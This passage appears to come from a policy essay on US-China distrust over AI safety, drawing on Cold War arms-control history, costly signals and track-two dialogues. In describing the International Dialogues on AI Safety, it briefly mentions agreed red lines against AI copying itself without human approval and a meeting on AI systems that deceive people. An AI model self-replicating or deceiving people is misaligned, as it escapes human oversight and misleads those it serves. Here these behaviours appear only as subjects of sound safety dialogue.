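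These two histories illustrate the model but cannot show how often it holds. The timing of the Soviet reforms also limits how much they can explain. Moscow accepted inspections at Stockholm before it released Sakharov. Gates was still unconvinced a year after the release, and a senior CIA analyst recalled that sceptics could dismiss the reforms until Gorbachev restructured the leadership in the autumn of 1988. By then the INF Treaty was already in force. The reforms probably made the treaty easier to sign and ratify, but they seem to have helped later agreements more.

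Domestic AI safety rules look like a promising signal of this kind, but their link to foreign policy is weak. A country that makes its laboratories test models for dangerous abilities protects its own citizens whether or not its rival does the same, so β is high. However, China could regulate its AI companies strictly to keep control of information and still want to overtake the American armed forces. A rival can also read intentions into looser rules. Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on the day he took office in January 2025, and that June his administration removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington was putting speed first.

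### What each side thinks the other is after

Many Chinese specialists suspect that American talk of AI safety is a way of holding China back. Xiao writes that many in China see "a strategic intent to contain China's development" behind it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. An editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Two days later, Qi (2026) reported in the same newspaper, in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, that Chinese experts saw no real difference between Americans who wanted a slowdown and those who opposed one. The experts said both groups wanted to contain China.

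The suspicion of Amodei's proposal has some basis, although a theory that counts opposite policies as evidence of the same plot is almost impossible to disprove. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted to block sales of chip-making equipment to China and close its access to foreign data centres, when China had an estimated one-seventh of America's computing power. A slowdown on those terms would preserve the American lead. Scott Bessent gave Beijing another reason to worry in May, when he said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

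In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai says China would exchange incident reports and testing methods on an equal footing, but would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". That objection is easier to meet than a general suspicion of motives, because two governments can write a procedure together.

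American officials, in turn, suspect that Beijing talks in order to catch up, and they tend to express this through remarks about chips and spies. Fudan University quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying it would be "dumb" to sell the best chips to "a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog it". Bessent said in May that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that American officials also accuse China of sending spies to unofficial talks.

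Americans who have negotiated with China doubt its seriousness for a more practical reason. Seth Center, who helped lead the American team in Geneva, complained that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" does not suit such a new subject. Washington had wanted a working group of officials with technical knowledge and the authority to negotiate. Sending such officials would be a modest sign of seriousness, because a government that only wanted to collect information would have little reason to let its delegates agree to anything.

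One reason to be suspicious of China's interest in AI safety may be weakening. China has often asked for looser chip controls in return for talking about AI, which made that interest look like a bargaining tactic. An adviser to the Chinese government said in *Deep mutual distrust* that Beijing may no longer feel the need to link the talks to chip controls, because Chinese laboratories have released so many impressive models since April.

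Actions that require a sacrifice would be more convincing than further statements. China could delay the free release of a powerful model until it had fixed a dangerous ability that its own testers had found. It would lose influence and customers abroad, which a government that cared only about catching up would be reluctant to give up. The United States could limit a risky kind of training in its own laboratories for a fixed period without first asking China to do the same. A government that used safety only as a weapon against China would not want to give up part of its lead. Trump has ruled out anything like this for now, rejecting Amodei's slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins".

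Sofaer's rules would require less of either government. Washington has already followed one of them by talking about incidents while the dispute over chips continues, but it has not refrained from boasting. Each time Bessent tells an American audience that China agreed to talks because it is behind, he makes it harder for Chinese officials to defend the talks at home.

### Twelve rounds of unofficial talks

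Scientists helped the superpowers test each other's intentions before their governments were ready to do so themselves. In July 1986, under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, American seismologists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, set up instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Governments had argued since the 1950s about whether Moscow would allow seismic stations on Soviet soil. The experiment bound neither government and exposed few Soviet secrets because Gorbachev had suspended testing.

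American and Chinese specialists have held track-two dialogues on AI for seven years. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began the longest-running one in October 2019 and have held twelve rounds, according to Yaqi Li's essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). Private foundations pay for the dialogue, and the delegations have included nearly 40 experts. It continued through the pandemic and two changes of American president.

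Its most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms in national security, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. The glossary prints American and Chinese definitions side by side, which may be why other accounts say the two sides never agreed on one. A reader can learn what a Chinese official means by a term, even when an American would mean something else.

Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together leading scientists from China and the West five times since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people. The Carnegie Endowment in Washington and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, also worked on joint reports in 2024 and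 2025. In addition, 88 people from 11 countries, including Chinese researchers, signed a list of priorities for AI safety research drawn up in Singapore.

Li argues that this cooperation grew stronger while official relations were getting worse. The figures show that it survived and that people kept coming, but not that it made either government less suspicious. Li also acknowledges that little of the work reaches officials. In Washington, the people who attend these dialogues have little contact with those who advise Congress on competition with China. Chinese participants are closer to their government, which gives them more influence but leaves Americans unsure whether they are hearing personal opinions or the official line.

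No one has the job of passing the glossary's definitions to the American agency that writes technical standards for AI, either. Officers on the AI incident channel could use the definitions sooner. An officer who receives a warning from the other capital needs to know what its words mean, even without agreeing with the choice of words.
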